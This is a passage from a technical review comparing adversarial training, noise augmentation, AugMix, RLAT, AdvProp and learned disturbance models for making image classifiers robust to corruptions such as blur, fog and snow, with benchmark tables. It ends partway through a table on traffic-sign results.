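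Most of the gain from adversarial training came from the three noise corruptions, where average accuracy rose from 58.5% to 77.8%. Average accuracy on the other twelve corruptions rose by only one point, from 80.7%. This fits the geometric link between attacks and Gaussian noise, which gives little reason to expect gains on blur or weather. Noise augmentation with a maximum of 0.1 lowered the average on the twelve non-noise corruptions to 79.4%.

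Ford and colleagues could not repeat the comparison on ImageNet because nobody had released a robust ImageNet network at the time. A year later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues did so in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, testing three published robust networks against ordinary versions of the same design. The figures are accuracies.

| Network | Training | ImageNet-C | Without the noise corruptions |
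|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 29.1% | 32.0% |
| ResNet-152 | Ordinary | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| ResNet-152 | Adversarial | 35.0% | 35.9% |
| AlexNet | Ordinary | 21.1% | 23.9% |
| AlexNet | Universal adversarial | 22.2% | 23.1% |

Universal adversarial training uses a single perturbation for all images instead of computing one for each. The network trained this way gained about one point, but the gain disappears without the noise corruptions. The other two networks each lost about ten points.

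Lower accuracy on clean images helps explain those losses, since a network that does much worse on clean images is unlikely to do well on blurred ones. In a separate test by Rusak and colleagues, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 60.5% of clean images correctly, against 75.2% for the ordinary one.

Training with random noise worked much better in the same study. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise added to half of each batch. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Some of that gain is unsurprising because ImageNet-C includes Gaussian noise, but accuracy still rose from 42.3% to 47.1% when the noise corruptions were excluded.

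The noise had to be strong, with the best σ at about 0.5, or half the full brightness range. The 2018 version of the benchmark paper tested a related method with uniform noise of at most 0.1, and every setting did worse than ordinary training.

### The effect of the perturbation radius

Kireev and colleagues pointed out that the earlier studies had used published robust networks without adjusting the radius. They trained their own networks, using a small design called ResNet-18, and varied the radius. On CIFAR-10-C, ordinary training gave 74.6% accuracy. Adversarial training gave 73.8% at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, but 82.7% at 1/255.

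The pattern for ℓ2 training is the same:

| ℓ2 radius in training | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C | 74.6% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 83.4% | 82.9% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

The best ℓ2 radius, 0.1, is much smaller than the 0.5 that researchers commonly use to study ℓ2 attacks. A perturbation of 0.1 spread evenly over all 3,072 numbers in the image changes each by less than half a brightness step. Even a radius of 0.01, about a twentieth of a step per number, adds 3.6 points.

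Kireev and colleagues explain the curve as a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. At a radius of 1/255, clean accuracy is 93.3%, only slightly below the 95.1% from ordinary training. As the radius grows, clean accuracy keeps falling, which eventually lowers corruption accuracy too. No single radius is best for every corruption. The best radius is 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise.

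At very small radii, adversarial training should behave much like a simpler method that penalises the size of the loss gradient at each image. Kireev and colleagues also tuned that penalty, but it reached only about 78%, so it does not explain the gain from adversarial training.

The radius does not explain every difference between the studies. The network that gained 4.6 points in Ford and colleagues' test was trained at 8/255, the same radius at which Kireev and colleagues found a small loss. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to their smaller network and different training settings. When they used Ford and colleagues' larger design and tuned the radius, ℓ∞ training raised accuracy from 75.6% to 84.8%.

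The benefit nearly disappeared on larger photographs. Searching for the best radius on all of ImageNet was impractical, so Kireev and colleagues used ImageNet-100, which keeps every tenth class. Accuracy on the corrupted images was 47.5% with ordinary training, 47.7% with ℓ∞ training and 48.4% with ℓ2 training.

The 0.9-point gain from ℓ2 training depends on the severity of the corruption. At the mildest severity, the ℓ2-trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one (70.1% against 70.9%), and at the highest it did better (27.9% against 25.4%). Kireev and colleagues report no repeated runs on ImageNet-100, so it is hard to tell how much of such a small difference is due to chance. Adversarial training with a small radius seems to avoid the ten-point losses in Rusak and colleagues' table, but on photographs of this size it performs only about as well as ordinary training.

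### Comparison with random noise and AugMix

Kireev and colleagues also trained the same network with the main competing methods and tuned each method's settings. The last two columns give calibration error on the corrupted images, where lower is better.

| Training | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C | Accuracy, ImageNet-100-C | Calibration error, CIFAR-10-C | Calibration error, ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
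| Ordinary | 74.6% | 47.5% | 16.6% | 10.0% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 82.7% | 47.7% | 10.8% | 12.4% |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 83.4% | 48.4% | 10.5% | 9.4% |
| RLAT | 84.1% | 48.8% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 80.5% | 46.7% | 13.2% | 11.7% |
| Gaussian noise on half of each batch | 85.0% | 55.2% | 9.1% | 6.1% |
| AugMix | 86.6% | 52.3% | 6.9% | 7.5% |
| AugMix with consistency term | 88.6% | 59.3% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
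| AugMix with consistency term and RLAT | 89.6% | 61.1% | 5.4% | 1.8% |

Half-batch noise beats every form of adversarial training used alone, but on CIFAR-10-C its lead comes from the noise corruptions. On the other twelve corruptions, accuracy averages 80.1% for ordinary training, 83.8% for ℓ2 adversarial training and 83.9% for half-batch noise. Adversarial training therefore improves robustness to blur, weather and digital corruptions on average, but random noise improves it just as much with less computation.

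The gap on ImageNet-100-C is large and harder to dismiss. Adding noise to half of each training batch raised accuracy by 7.7 points over ordinary training, while ℓ2 adversarial training raised it by 0.9. But the noise also lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.8 points, compared with 0.3 for ℓ2 training.

Adding noise to every training image works much worse than leaving half of each batch clean, because the network adapts to one strength of noise. Kireev and colleagues call this σ-overfitting. At σ = 0.05, the noise nearly always has a length of about 2.77, and training on it does nothing to keep the loss low for images closer to the original. Leaving half of the batch clean largely fixes the problem because the network also has to classify the original images correctly.

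Adversarial training doesn't have this problem, because attacked images can lie anywhere within the radius, including very near the clean image. Training with 50% or 100% attacked images gives nearly the same result.

σ-overfitting was worse on ImageNet-100. When every image carried noise, the best strength was the smallest one tried, σ = 0.001, and even that did worse than no noise at all. Half-batch noise also had a weak spot. The network's loss was about 1.6 times as high at σ = 0.2 as at σ = 0.45. A better mixture of noise strengths might therefore beat the 55.2% in the table.

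AugMix, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes a different approach. It applies short random chains of simple operations, such as rotating an image or reducing its number of colours, and blends the results with the original. Its consistency term adds a penalty to the loss when the network gives different answers for versions of the same image:

$$L(x,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(p(x),\,p(x'),\,p(x'')\big)$$

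Here x′ and x″ are two augmented copies of x, p is the network's predicted probabilities, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when the three predictions agree. With this term, AugMix beats ℓ2 adversarial training by 5.2 points on CIFAR-10-C and by 10.9 on ImageNet-100-C.

AugMix leaves out operations such as changes of contrast and brightness, because the benchmark tests them. Rusak and colleagues note that some overlap may remain, since reducing the number of colours looks a lot like JPEG compression. The scores don't reflect one advantage of adversarial training, which is that researchers don't have to guess which disturbances will occur. They can therefore tailor it to the test only by choosing the radius and norm.

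### Perturbing the network's internal features

Since the ℓ2 norm had worked better than the ℓ∞ norm, Kireev and colleagues tried LPIPS, a learned similarity measure that is closer to human perception. LPIPS runs two images through a network and compares their activations, the values that the network's internal layers compute. Training against the most damaging image within a given LPIPS distance is possible in principle but slow in practice, because there is no simple formula for moving an image that exceeds this distance back to the nearest permitted one. Fast PAT, an existing approximation, took 9.4 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.8 hours for ordinary training.

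Their alternative, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), perturbs the activations directly:

1. Run the image through the network and compute how the loss changes with the image and with the activations in several layers.
2. Perturb the image and each of those layers in the direction that raises the loss, up to a separate ℓ2 limit for each.
3. Update the weights on the perturbed computation.

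RLAT relaxes the problem by not requiring any real image to produce the perturbed activations. This removes the slow step and cuts training time to 1.8 hours. Most of the perturbations are therefore not changes to the input, so RLAT is only partly adversarial training in the usual sense.

On its own, RLAT is 0.7 points more accurate than ℓ2 adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C and 0.4 points more accurate on ImageNet-100-C. The CIFAR-10-C gain is probably real, because RLAT's accuracy on that dataset had a standard deviation of 0.2 points over three runs.

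RLAT is more useful when added to other methods than on its own. On ImageNet-100-C, it raised the accuracy of plain AugMix from 52.3% to 54.8%, a larger gain than it gave ordinary training. With the consistency term, it raised AugMix from 59.3% to 61.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 88.4% to 87.1%. DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through a deliberately damaged image-processing network. Adding RLAT to it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 85.3% to 87.8%.

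Adding ordinary ℓ2 adversarial training to AugMix with the consistency term raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 88.6% to 89.0%, while adding RLAT instead raised it to 89.6%. Adversarial training therefore seems to improve robustness in a way that AugMix does not.

It is unclear whether RLAT also helps when combined with half-batch noise, because Kireev and colleagues did not report that combination. In their closest test, adding RLAT to a method that trains on learned noise gained only 0.6 points on ImageNet-100-C.

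*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes a more direct combination, which replaces one of the two augmented copies in AugMix's consistency term with an attacked image. The method is meant to resist both attacks and corruptions, but it gives up some robustness to attacks to keep accuracy on clean images high.

### Calibration

On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training improved the networks' calibration as well as their accuracy. With ℓ2 training, calibration error, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, fell from 16.6% to 10.5%. Part of an ordinary network's calibration error comes from general overconfidence, which can be reduced by temperature rescaling, a standard correction that softens all the predicted probabilities by the same factor. After Kireev and colleagues applied it to both networks, the error was 11.3% for the ordinary network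 and 5.8% for the adversarially trained one, so general overconfidence did not explain all of the advantage. On clean images, adversarial training raised calibration error slightly, from 2.9% to 3.7%.

Calibration kept improving as the radius grew, but accuracy did not, so choosing the radius by calibration alone would make it too large. On ImageNet-100-C, ℓ2 training reduced calibration error only from 10.0% to 9.4%, and ℓ∞ training raised it to 12.4%. Half-batch noise and AugMix with its consistency term both did better than ℓ2 or ℓ∞ training on both datasets.

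### AdvProp and separate normalisation statistics

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, found another way to limit the cost to clean accuracy. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales internal values by their mean and variance over the current batch of images. Xie and colleagues argued that attacked images have different statistics from clean ones, so a mixed batch gives the wrong mean and variance for both. Their method, AdvProp, keeps two sets of normalisation layers and shares all the other weights:

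1. Attack a batch of clean images, using the auxiliary normalisation layers.
2. Run the clean images through the main normalisation layers and the attacked images through the auxiliary ones.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights.

After training, the auxiliary layers are no longer needed, so the finished network is no larger or slower than an ordinary one.

Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp on ImageNet with EfficientNets, a family of networks numbered from B0 (the smallest) to B7. The attacks had an ℓ∞ radius between 1/255 and 4/255, depending on the network. Training B3 on attacked images alone reduced its clean accuracy from 81.7% to 78.2%. AdvProp raised B7's clean accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%. On ImageNet-C, it improved every network they tested, lowering the mCE of B0 from 70.7% to 66.2% and that of B7 from 59.4% to 52.9%.

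AdvProp also works on ResNet-50. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which looks for ways to reduce the computation the method needs, reports that a re-implementation improved clean accuracy by 0.8 points and the ImageNet-C score by 6.5. In Rusak and colleagues' test, ordinary adversarial training had lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by ten points. Training on attacked images therefore need not harm a network, and the damage seems to come from the size of the perturbations and how the network trains on them.

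AlexNet gets about 79% of ImageNet-C images wrong, so if AdvProp's 6.5-point gain is in mCE, it corresponds to roughly 5 points of accuracy. Rusak and colleagues gained about 10 points on ResNet-50 by training with tuned Gaussian noise, or 5 when the noise corruptions are excluded from the score. The comparison is rough because the training recipes differ, but it gives no sign that AdvProp helps more than random noise.

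Kireev and colleagues doubt that the separate statistics are necessary. On CIFAR-10-C, AdvProp reached 82.9% accuracy, against 82.7% for plain ℓ∞ training at a well-chosen radius, and AdvProp can take up to 50% longer to train. But they did not include AdvProp in their ImageNet-100 comparison, where plain ℓ∞ training gained almost nothing, so the separate statistics may matter more on larger photographs.

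### Weak points in the experiments

Kireev and colleagues tuned their methods on the test corruptions. When they chose the radius again using the four spare corruptions, it changed in only one case, and the test accuracy in that case stayed the same. This suggests that tuning on the test corruptions did little to inflate the results for adversarial training, where they were choosing a single number from a short list. They did not repeat the check for the noise baseline, whose strength they tuned on a test that includes Gaussian noise, so its accuracy may be slightly inflated.

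A less obvious problem is that Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files, so every corruption includes some compression. Ford and colleagues tested an Inception v3 network trained with noise on the strongest Gaussian noise. It classified 57% of images correctly when they added the noise in memory, but 10% when they used the published files, which have the same kind and strength of noise. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

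The JPEG artefacts also change how much noise augmentation appears to help. Averaged over all severities of Gaussian noise, augmentation raised Inception v3's accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% when the noise was added in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the published files. Tests in memory can therefore lead to a very different conclusion from tests on the files. Ford and colleagues found a gain from adversarial training, while Rusak and colleagues found a loss. The artefacts cannot explain this difference, because the gain was on CIFAR-10-C, which has no JPEG artefacts of this kind.

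Success on these corruptions is also weak evidence of robustness to other changes. Kireev and colleagues tested their ImageNet-100 networks on photographs selected because classifiers tend to get them wrong, and on paintings and sculptures. The ℓ2-trained network scored 5.5% on the photographs and 33.2% on the artworks, compared with 5.9% and 33.2% for the ordinary network.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

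Recent work on these benchmarks often omits ordinary adversarial training. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) compares its method on CIFAR-10-C with nine others, including AugMix, DeepAugment and several kinds of random noise. None of the nine trains on attacks computed against the model.

Researchers still use adversarial methods in altered forms. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) uses pictures of traffic signs to compare AugMix with adversarial training that searches for the most harmful output of a learned model of snow or rain. Standard adversarial training searches instead for small changes within a norm.

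*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ranks methods more directly on ImageNet-C. Discrete adversarial training, which attacks a compressed representation of the image instead of its pixels, reached 41.1%, against 39.2% for ordinary training. Four of the ten other entries did better, although two of those used stronger augmentation or an improved training recipe. One of the four, at 41.4%, randomly perturbs the network's weights during training and computes no attacks. The paper's new method, which selects and varies the parts of the network that corruptions disturb least, reached 42.7%, or 46.3% with strong augmentation.

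These scores look low compared with those Rusak and colleagues measured in 2020, which were 48.3% for AugMix and 49.4% for half-batch noise, also against a baseline of 39.2% for an ordinary network. The ranking depends heavily on how each network was trained, and Yang and colleagues took some results from the original papers and produced others themselves. In their own tests on ResNet-50, AugMix reduced mCE only from 76.7% to 72.8%, equivalent to about 3 points of accuracy. The AugMix network that Rusak and colleagues downloaded was 9 points more accurate than the ordinary one.

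## Experiments that vary the noise or the adversary

Average accuracy on the common corruptions can hide large losses on some of them. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the average on CIFAR-10, but at the most severe reduction in contrast, the adversarially trained network classified only 55.3% of images correctly, against 85.7% for the ordinary network. In the densest fog, the figures were 44.2% and 76.6%. A network trained with noise augmentation at a maximum σ of 0.1 was even less accurate, with 19.4% on contrast and 38.0% on fog.

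Some researchers have varied the test noise to find out why adversarial training helps with one disturbance and hurts with another. Others have changed the attack used in training so that it searches among realistic disturbances, such as snow, instead of arbitrary pixel changes.

### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across an image. A sky that darkens gradually towards the horizon has a low spatial frequency, and the weave of a jacket has a high one. The Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of striped patterns of different widths and directions, and gives the strength of each. Broad stripes are low frequencies and narrow stripes are high ones. Removing the high frequencies blurs a picture, and removing the low ones leaves only faint edges and textures.

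Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues measured which frequencies each corruption changes in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). They subtracted the clean image from the corrupted one and took the Fourier transform of the difference. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it has a larger share of high-frequency content than a photograph. Blur removes fine detail, so it also changes mainly the high frequencies.

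Fog and low contrast mostly change an image's low frequencies. Lowering the contrast shrinks every pixel's distance from the average brightness by the same factor, so the change has the same mix of frequencies as the photograph, which is mostly low. Fog adds a smooth, pale layer, which is also mostly low-frequency.

Yin and colleagues proposed that adversarial training and noise augmentation both make a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones. Such a network should do better when noise or blur spoils the fine detail, but worse when fog or low contrast spoils the broad patterns of light and dark it now depends on.

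### Mapping a network's sensitivity

To test this, Yin and colleagues made what they call a Fourier heat map, which shows how often a network errs when someone adds a single striped pattern to its input:

1. Pick one frequency and direction, and build the striped pattern U with an ℓ2 norm of 1.
2. Scale the pattern to a chosen norm v and add it to a test image or subtract it, choosing at random for each colour channel.
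3. Do this for many test images and record the error rate.
4. Colour one point on the map according to that error rate, then repeat for the next pattern. The lowest frequencies go in the centre of the map.

As a formula, the disturbed image is

$$\tilde{X}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

where r is +1 or −1 and (i, j) is the pattern's position on the map. The norm was 4 for CIFAR-10 and 15.7 for the larger ImageNet pictures.

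On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network was highly sensitive to every pattern except the lowest-frequency ones. The adversarially trained and noise-augmented networks were far more robust at high frequencies, but slightly less robust than the ordinary network at the very lowest. Noise augmentation had the same effect on ImageNet, where no adversarially trained network was compared.

Yin and colleagues got similar results with random noise restricted to a band of frequencies and fixed at a norm of 8. With noise in the narrowest low-frequency band, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two. With high-frequency noise, the other two did much better than the ordinary network.

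Attacks on the ordinary network had more high-frequency content than natural images do. This may be how adversarial training produces this bias, because training on such attacks discourages reliance on fine detail. Attacks on the adversarially trained network had a mix of frequencies much like that of natural images, which would fit with its remaining weaknesses being at lower frequencies. But filtering out high frequencies is not enough to defend the ordinary network, because it is vulnerable at almost every frequency.

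### A filter in place of adversarial training

The heat maps show only a correlation between the training methods and the bias. For a more direct test, Yin and colleagues added the bias themselves by training an otherwise ordinary network with a low-pass filter in front of it, which removes high frequencies from the image. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10, and its averages cover the same fifteen corruptions that Ford and colleagues used. AutoAugment is a mixture of image operations that an automated search selected for clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues left out its brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark tests them.

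| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 67.7% | 56.8% | 90.0% | 82.3% | 77.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 72.6% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Noise augmentation | 93.7% | 92.3% | 80.5% | 71.9% | 57.0% | 82.9% |
| Low-pass filter | 92.4% | 74.5% | 87.7% | 81.9% | 69.2% | 83.0% |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 78.3% | 76.2% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 86.1% |

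The filter reproduces the pattern of gains and losses without any attacks or added noise, which is good evidence for the frequency account. It also beats adversarial training on average and takes almost no extra computation. The reverse experiment on ImageNet fits the account too. Removing the lowest frequencies raised accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and on low contrast from 44.5% to 49.1%, but lowered it on shot noise from 42.9% to 38.4%.

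The adversarially trained network is 9 points less accurate than the ordinary one on clean images, which explains some of the gap between them on fog and contrast. On contrast, the gap is only 5 points in this table. It was three times as large in Ford and colleagues' study because their ordinary network averaged 92.2% on contrast, 10 points more than the one here. On fog, the gap is 17 or 18 points in both studies, about twice what the lower clean accuracy would explain.

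Whether adversarial training does better than ordinary training also depends on the measure. Yin and colleagues also computed the mean corruption error relative to their ordinary network, which therefore scores 100%. Noise augmentation scores 98% and AutoAugment 64%, but adversarial training scores 108%, which is worse than the ordinary network even though its average accuracy is higher. This measure gives more weight to corruptions on which the ordinary network rarely errs. On changes of brightness, for example, adversarial training raises the error rate from 5% to 13%, a small loss in accuracy but more than twice as many errors.

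AutoAugment also shows that a network can improve on noise and blur without getting worse on fog. It did better than ordinary training on every corruption except pixelation, although it helped less against noise than noise augmentation did.

### An attempted repair with low-frequency noise

If training on high-frequency noise protects against high-frequency corruptions, training on low-frequency noise might protect against fog. Yin and colleagues tried this with "fog noise", which is random noise with the same typical strength at each frequency as the benchmark's fog. It made the network more robust to single low-frequency patterns but much worse on fog itself:

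| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training with fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

Their explanation is that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies because photographs contain so much information at low ones, but it can't ignore the low ones without losing much more accuracy. In a separate experiment, they trained ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures, and accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones.

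Another possible reason is that fog noise is a poor copy of fog. It matches the strength of each frequency, but not how the frequencies combine into a smooth layer that makes the objects behind it look paler. Two disturbances can therefore have the same frequency profile but require different training.

### Later tests of the frequency account

ImageNet results on fog and low contrast support this account. Rusak and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks from other researchers and reported results for each corruption separately. Adversarial training reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 45.8% to 5.8% on fog and from 39.1% to 7.8% on low contrast. ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 49.1% to 4.6% on fog and from 42.8% to 9.3% on low contrast. These losses are far too large for lower clean accuracy to explain. A smaller radius reduces the losses but does not eliminate them, since Kireev and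 colleagues still found losses on both corruptions after tuning.

In the same breakdown, the results for blur and noise fit the account badly, because it predicts gains there. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on defocus blur from 38.7% to 21.4%, and on Gaussian noise from 29.3% to 20.5%. ResNet-152 lost 23 points on defocus blur and gained nothing on Gaussian noise. Among the corruptions that mainly affect fine detail, ResNet-50's accuracy improved only on glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. These networks may still be biased towards low frequencies, but that bias does not predict which corruptions they handle better than an ordinary network.

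Noise augmentation does not always cause a large loss of accuracy on fog. When Rusak and colleagues added noise to half of each training batch, ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 46% to 44% on fog and stayed at 39% on contrast. Keeping the other half clean may have limited the loss. JPEG artefacts in the test files may also have hidden some of it. In the densest fog, noise augmentation lowered Inception v3's accuracy from 51.0% to 39.6% when Ford and colleagues added the fog in memory, but only from 42.9% to 40.3% on the published JPEG files.

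Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, tested whether a gain on one family of corruptions carries over to another. A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into patches and computes how each patch relates to the others. They fine-tuned separate copies of one already trained on ImageNet, using 10,000 images with Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise, each at three strengths. The paper calls this "adversarial" training, but it is ordinary data augmentation because the blur and noise were not computed to fool the model.

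Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. Fine-tuning on either blur or noise made little or no difference to accuracy on the other. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

Gao and colleagues call blur a low-frequency corruption and noise a high-frequency one, so they present this result as a failure to transfer between frequency bands. Yin and colleagues classify most blur as high-frequency because it removes fine detail. Under their classification, training on either blur or noise should make the network rely less on fine detail, and so should help with the other corruption. The result therefore counts against a simple version of the frequency account.

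However, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned their network only briefly and tested it on only 1,000 images. When Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on noise for much longer and on far more images, its accuracy on defocus blur did rise, from 39% to 47%. Gao and colleagues also compared their network's internal features for clean and blurred copies of the same picture. The features were about as similar before fine-tuning as after, which suggests that the training had not changed the network deeply.

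### Learning realistic disturbances for the attack

Fog, snow and rain are hard to describe as small changes within a norm. A more direct approach is to replace the arbitrary pixel change in adversarial training with a model of the disturbance, G. It takes a clean picture x and a short list of numbers z, and returns a disturbed picture. The training problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{z\in Z}L\big(G(x,z),\,y;\,\theta\big)\right]$$

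where Z is the set of permitted values of z. One setting of z might produce light snow and another a blizzard. Standard adversarial training is the special case in which G simply adds z to the picture.

Most of these researchers build G from examples of the disturbance they will test on, so a gain over ordinary training is not transfer to a new kind of disturbance. It is more useful to compare the result with a network trained on random values of z, because this shows whether searching for the worst disturbance was worth the computation.

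**Learned noise.** Rusak and colleagues kept closest to ordinary noise augmentation. Their method, adversarial noise training, uses a small generator network to turn Gaussian noise into noise of another kind. The generator treats every pixel separately, so it can change the distribution of the noise, for example by making a few pixels very bright, but it cannot draw a pattern across the image. Training goes as follows:

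1. Update the generator so that its noise raises the classifier's loss, always scaling the noise to the same ℓ2 length.
2. Build a batch with 50% clean images, 30% with noise from the current generator and 20% with noise from saved earlier generators.
3. Update the classifier on this batch, then return to the first step.
4. At regular intervals, replace the generator with a new one trained from scratch against the current classifier.

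The generator's noise was much more harmful than Gaussian noise. An ordinary ResNet-50 got a typical picture wrong once Gaussian noise reached a length of 39.0, but the generator's noise had to reach only 16.2. Training against the generator raised these lengths to 136.7 for Gaussian noise and about 95 for the generator's noise. Training with tuned Gaussian noise raised them to only 74.8 and about 32.

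The gain on the common corruptions was much smaller. Adversarial noise training scored 51.1% on ImageNet-C, compared with 49.4% for tuned Gaussian noise. With the noise corruptions excluded, the scores were 47.7% and 47.1%. When Rusak and colleagues left out the saved generators, adversarial noise training fell below Gaussian noise on both measures, to 48.9% and 46.5%. Variety in the noise therefore seems to matter more than using the most harmful noise at each point in training.

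A second version of the generator could also form patterns up to three pixels across, which look a little like snowflakes. It raised accuracy on snow from 36% to 39% but slightly lowered average accuracy on non-noise corruptions, to 47.0%.

**Learned perturbation sets.** Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn the disturbance from pairs of pictures, each consisting of a clean picture and a disturbed copy. They use a conditional variational autoencoder. One part of this network looks at both pictures and compresses the difference between them into a code z. Another part takes the clean picture and z, and tries to reproduce the disturbed copy. After training, the permitted disturbances of a picture x are

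$$S(x)=\{\,G(x,z):\|z\|\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

The norm now limits the code z instead of the change in the pixels. A small step in z can add visible fog, which far exceeds the usual pixel limits.

Such a set is useful only if it resembles the real disturbance. Wong and Kolter ask that it contain a close copy of each real disturbed picture, so that the attack covers real conditions, and that random draws from it be likely to produce such pictures. They prove that training the autoencoder well enough guarantees both properties, with error bounds that depend on how well it has learned.

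They learned a set from twelve of the common corruptions on CIFAR-10, at the highest severity and excluding the noise corruptions. They used three other corruptions to test new conditions. The last column gives accuracy under attack within a large learned set that covers three quarters of the codes.

| Training | Clean | Twelve known corruptions | Three new corruptions | Attack within the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
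| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 10.1% |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 20.6% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 23.6% |
| AugMix | 92.0% | 68.8% | 82.9% | 16.8% |
| The corrupted images themselves | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 17.8% |
| Random draws from the set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial search in the set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 55.6% |

The two standard adversarially trained networks had not seen any of these corruptions, so their gains over ordinary training are transfer. None of those gains come from noise corruptions. But AugMix did just as well on the three new corruptions. The networks also came from different research groups, and Wong and Kolter point out that the methods have different goals and use different data.

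Training on random draws from the learned set worked better than training on the corrupted images Wong and Kolter had used to build it. The generator can blend corruptions and vary their strength, so the classifier trains on more varied images.

This advantage did not carry over to real lighting changes. Wong and Kolter used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions, and trained networks to label the material at every pixel. Training under a single lighting condition gave 37.2% accuracy on photographs with varied lighting. Adding random draws from a learned set of lighting changes raised accuracy to 41.5%, and adversarial search over that set raised it to 41.7%. Training directly on the photographs with varied lighting gave 45.2%.

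**Unpaired pictures.** It is hard to photograph the same street in sunshine and in snow with nothing else changed. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, avoid this by learning from two separate collections, such as signs in clear weather and different signs in snow. Their generator, an existing design called MUNIT, learns to separate the content of a picture from its conditions. It can then keep the sign and change the weather. They combine the generator with three training methods:

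- Model-based data augmentation (MDA) draws conditions at random and trains on all of them.
- Model-based robust training (MRT) also draws at random, but trains only on the draws with the highest loss.
- Model-based adversarial training (MAT) uses projected gradient steps to search for conditions that raise the loss.

All three also train on the clean pictures. In one test, Robey and colleagues learned a model of snow from clear signs and signs with snow at severity 2, then tested at severities up to 5. At severity 5, MRT reached 70.7%, compared with 60.9% for ordinary training and 61.8% for standard adversarial training, although both of those had seen labelled pictures of severity 2. The learned model therefore helped with heavier snow than the snow used to build it. The test had no random-draw control, so it is unclear whether choosing the most harmful draws contributed.

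Standard adversarial training gave inconsistent results on haze, which resembles fog. When both the adversarially trained network and the ordinary one had trained on some hazy pictures, the adversarially trained network scored 83.8% at severity 3, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary one. In another test, with no hazy pictures in training, it scored 50.9%, compared with 57.2% for ordinary training. These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that adversarial training fails on low-frequency disturbances.

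The same paper's comparison with AugMix is less informative because something had probably gone wrong with the AugMix baseline. On three ImageNet-C corruptions, AugMix scored about 1% in a task with fifty classes, where guessing would give 2%.

**Damaged image-processing networks.** *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) presents AdA, a method that needs no examples of the disturbance. AdA starts with an existing network that maps one image to another, for example to sharpen or compress it. It changes that network's weights until the output fools the classifier, then trains the classifier on the distorted images. DeepAugment is the natural comparison because it does something similar with random changes to the weights.

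AdA set a record for mean corruption error on CIFAR-10-C and beat DeepAugment and AugMix by a wide margin under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. It gained only slightly under natural distribution shifts. A version built on a single image-sharpening network had a mean error of 15.5% on the corruptions. Since AdA is not trained on the test corruptions, its gains are closer to transfer than those of methods trained on the corruption they are tested on, such as snow.

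### Snow and rain on traffic signs

*From Snow to Rain*, published in January 2026, compares these approaches on CURE-TSR, a collection of real and computer-generated traffic sign images in fourteen classes. The researchers trained a small four-layer network on 19,610 clear pictures, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and repeated every training run five times. Each type of weather had 3,334 test pictures at each of five severities.

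They used Robey and colleagues' generator and three training methods: MDA with one random draw, MRT with ten draws and MAT with ten gradient steps. The accuracies below are for the heaviest snow and rain. The last three methods were trained on generated weather of that severity.

| Training | Snow | Rain | Extra work for each batch |
|---|---|---|---|
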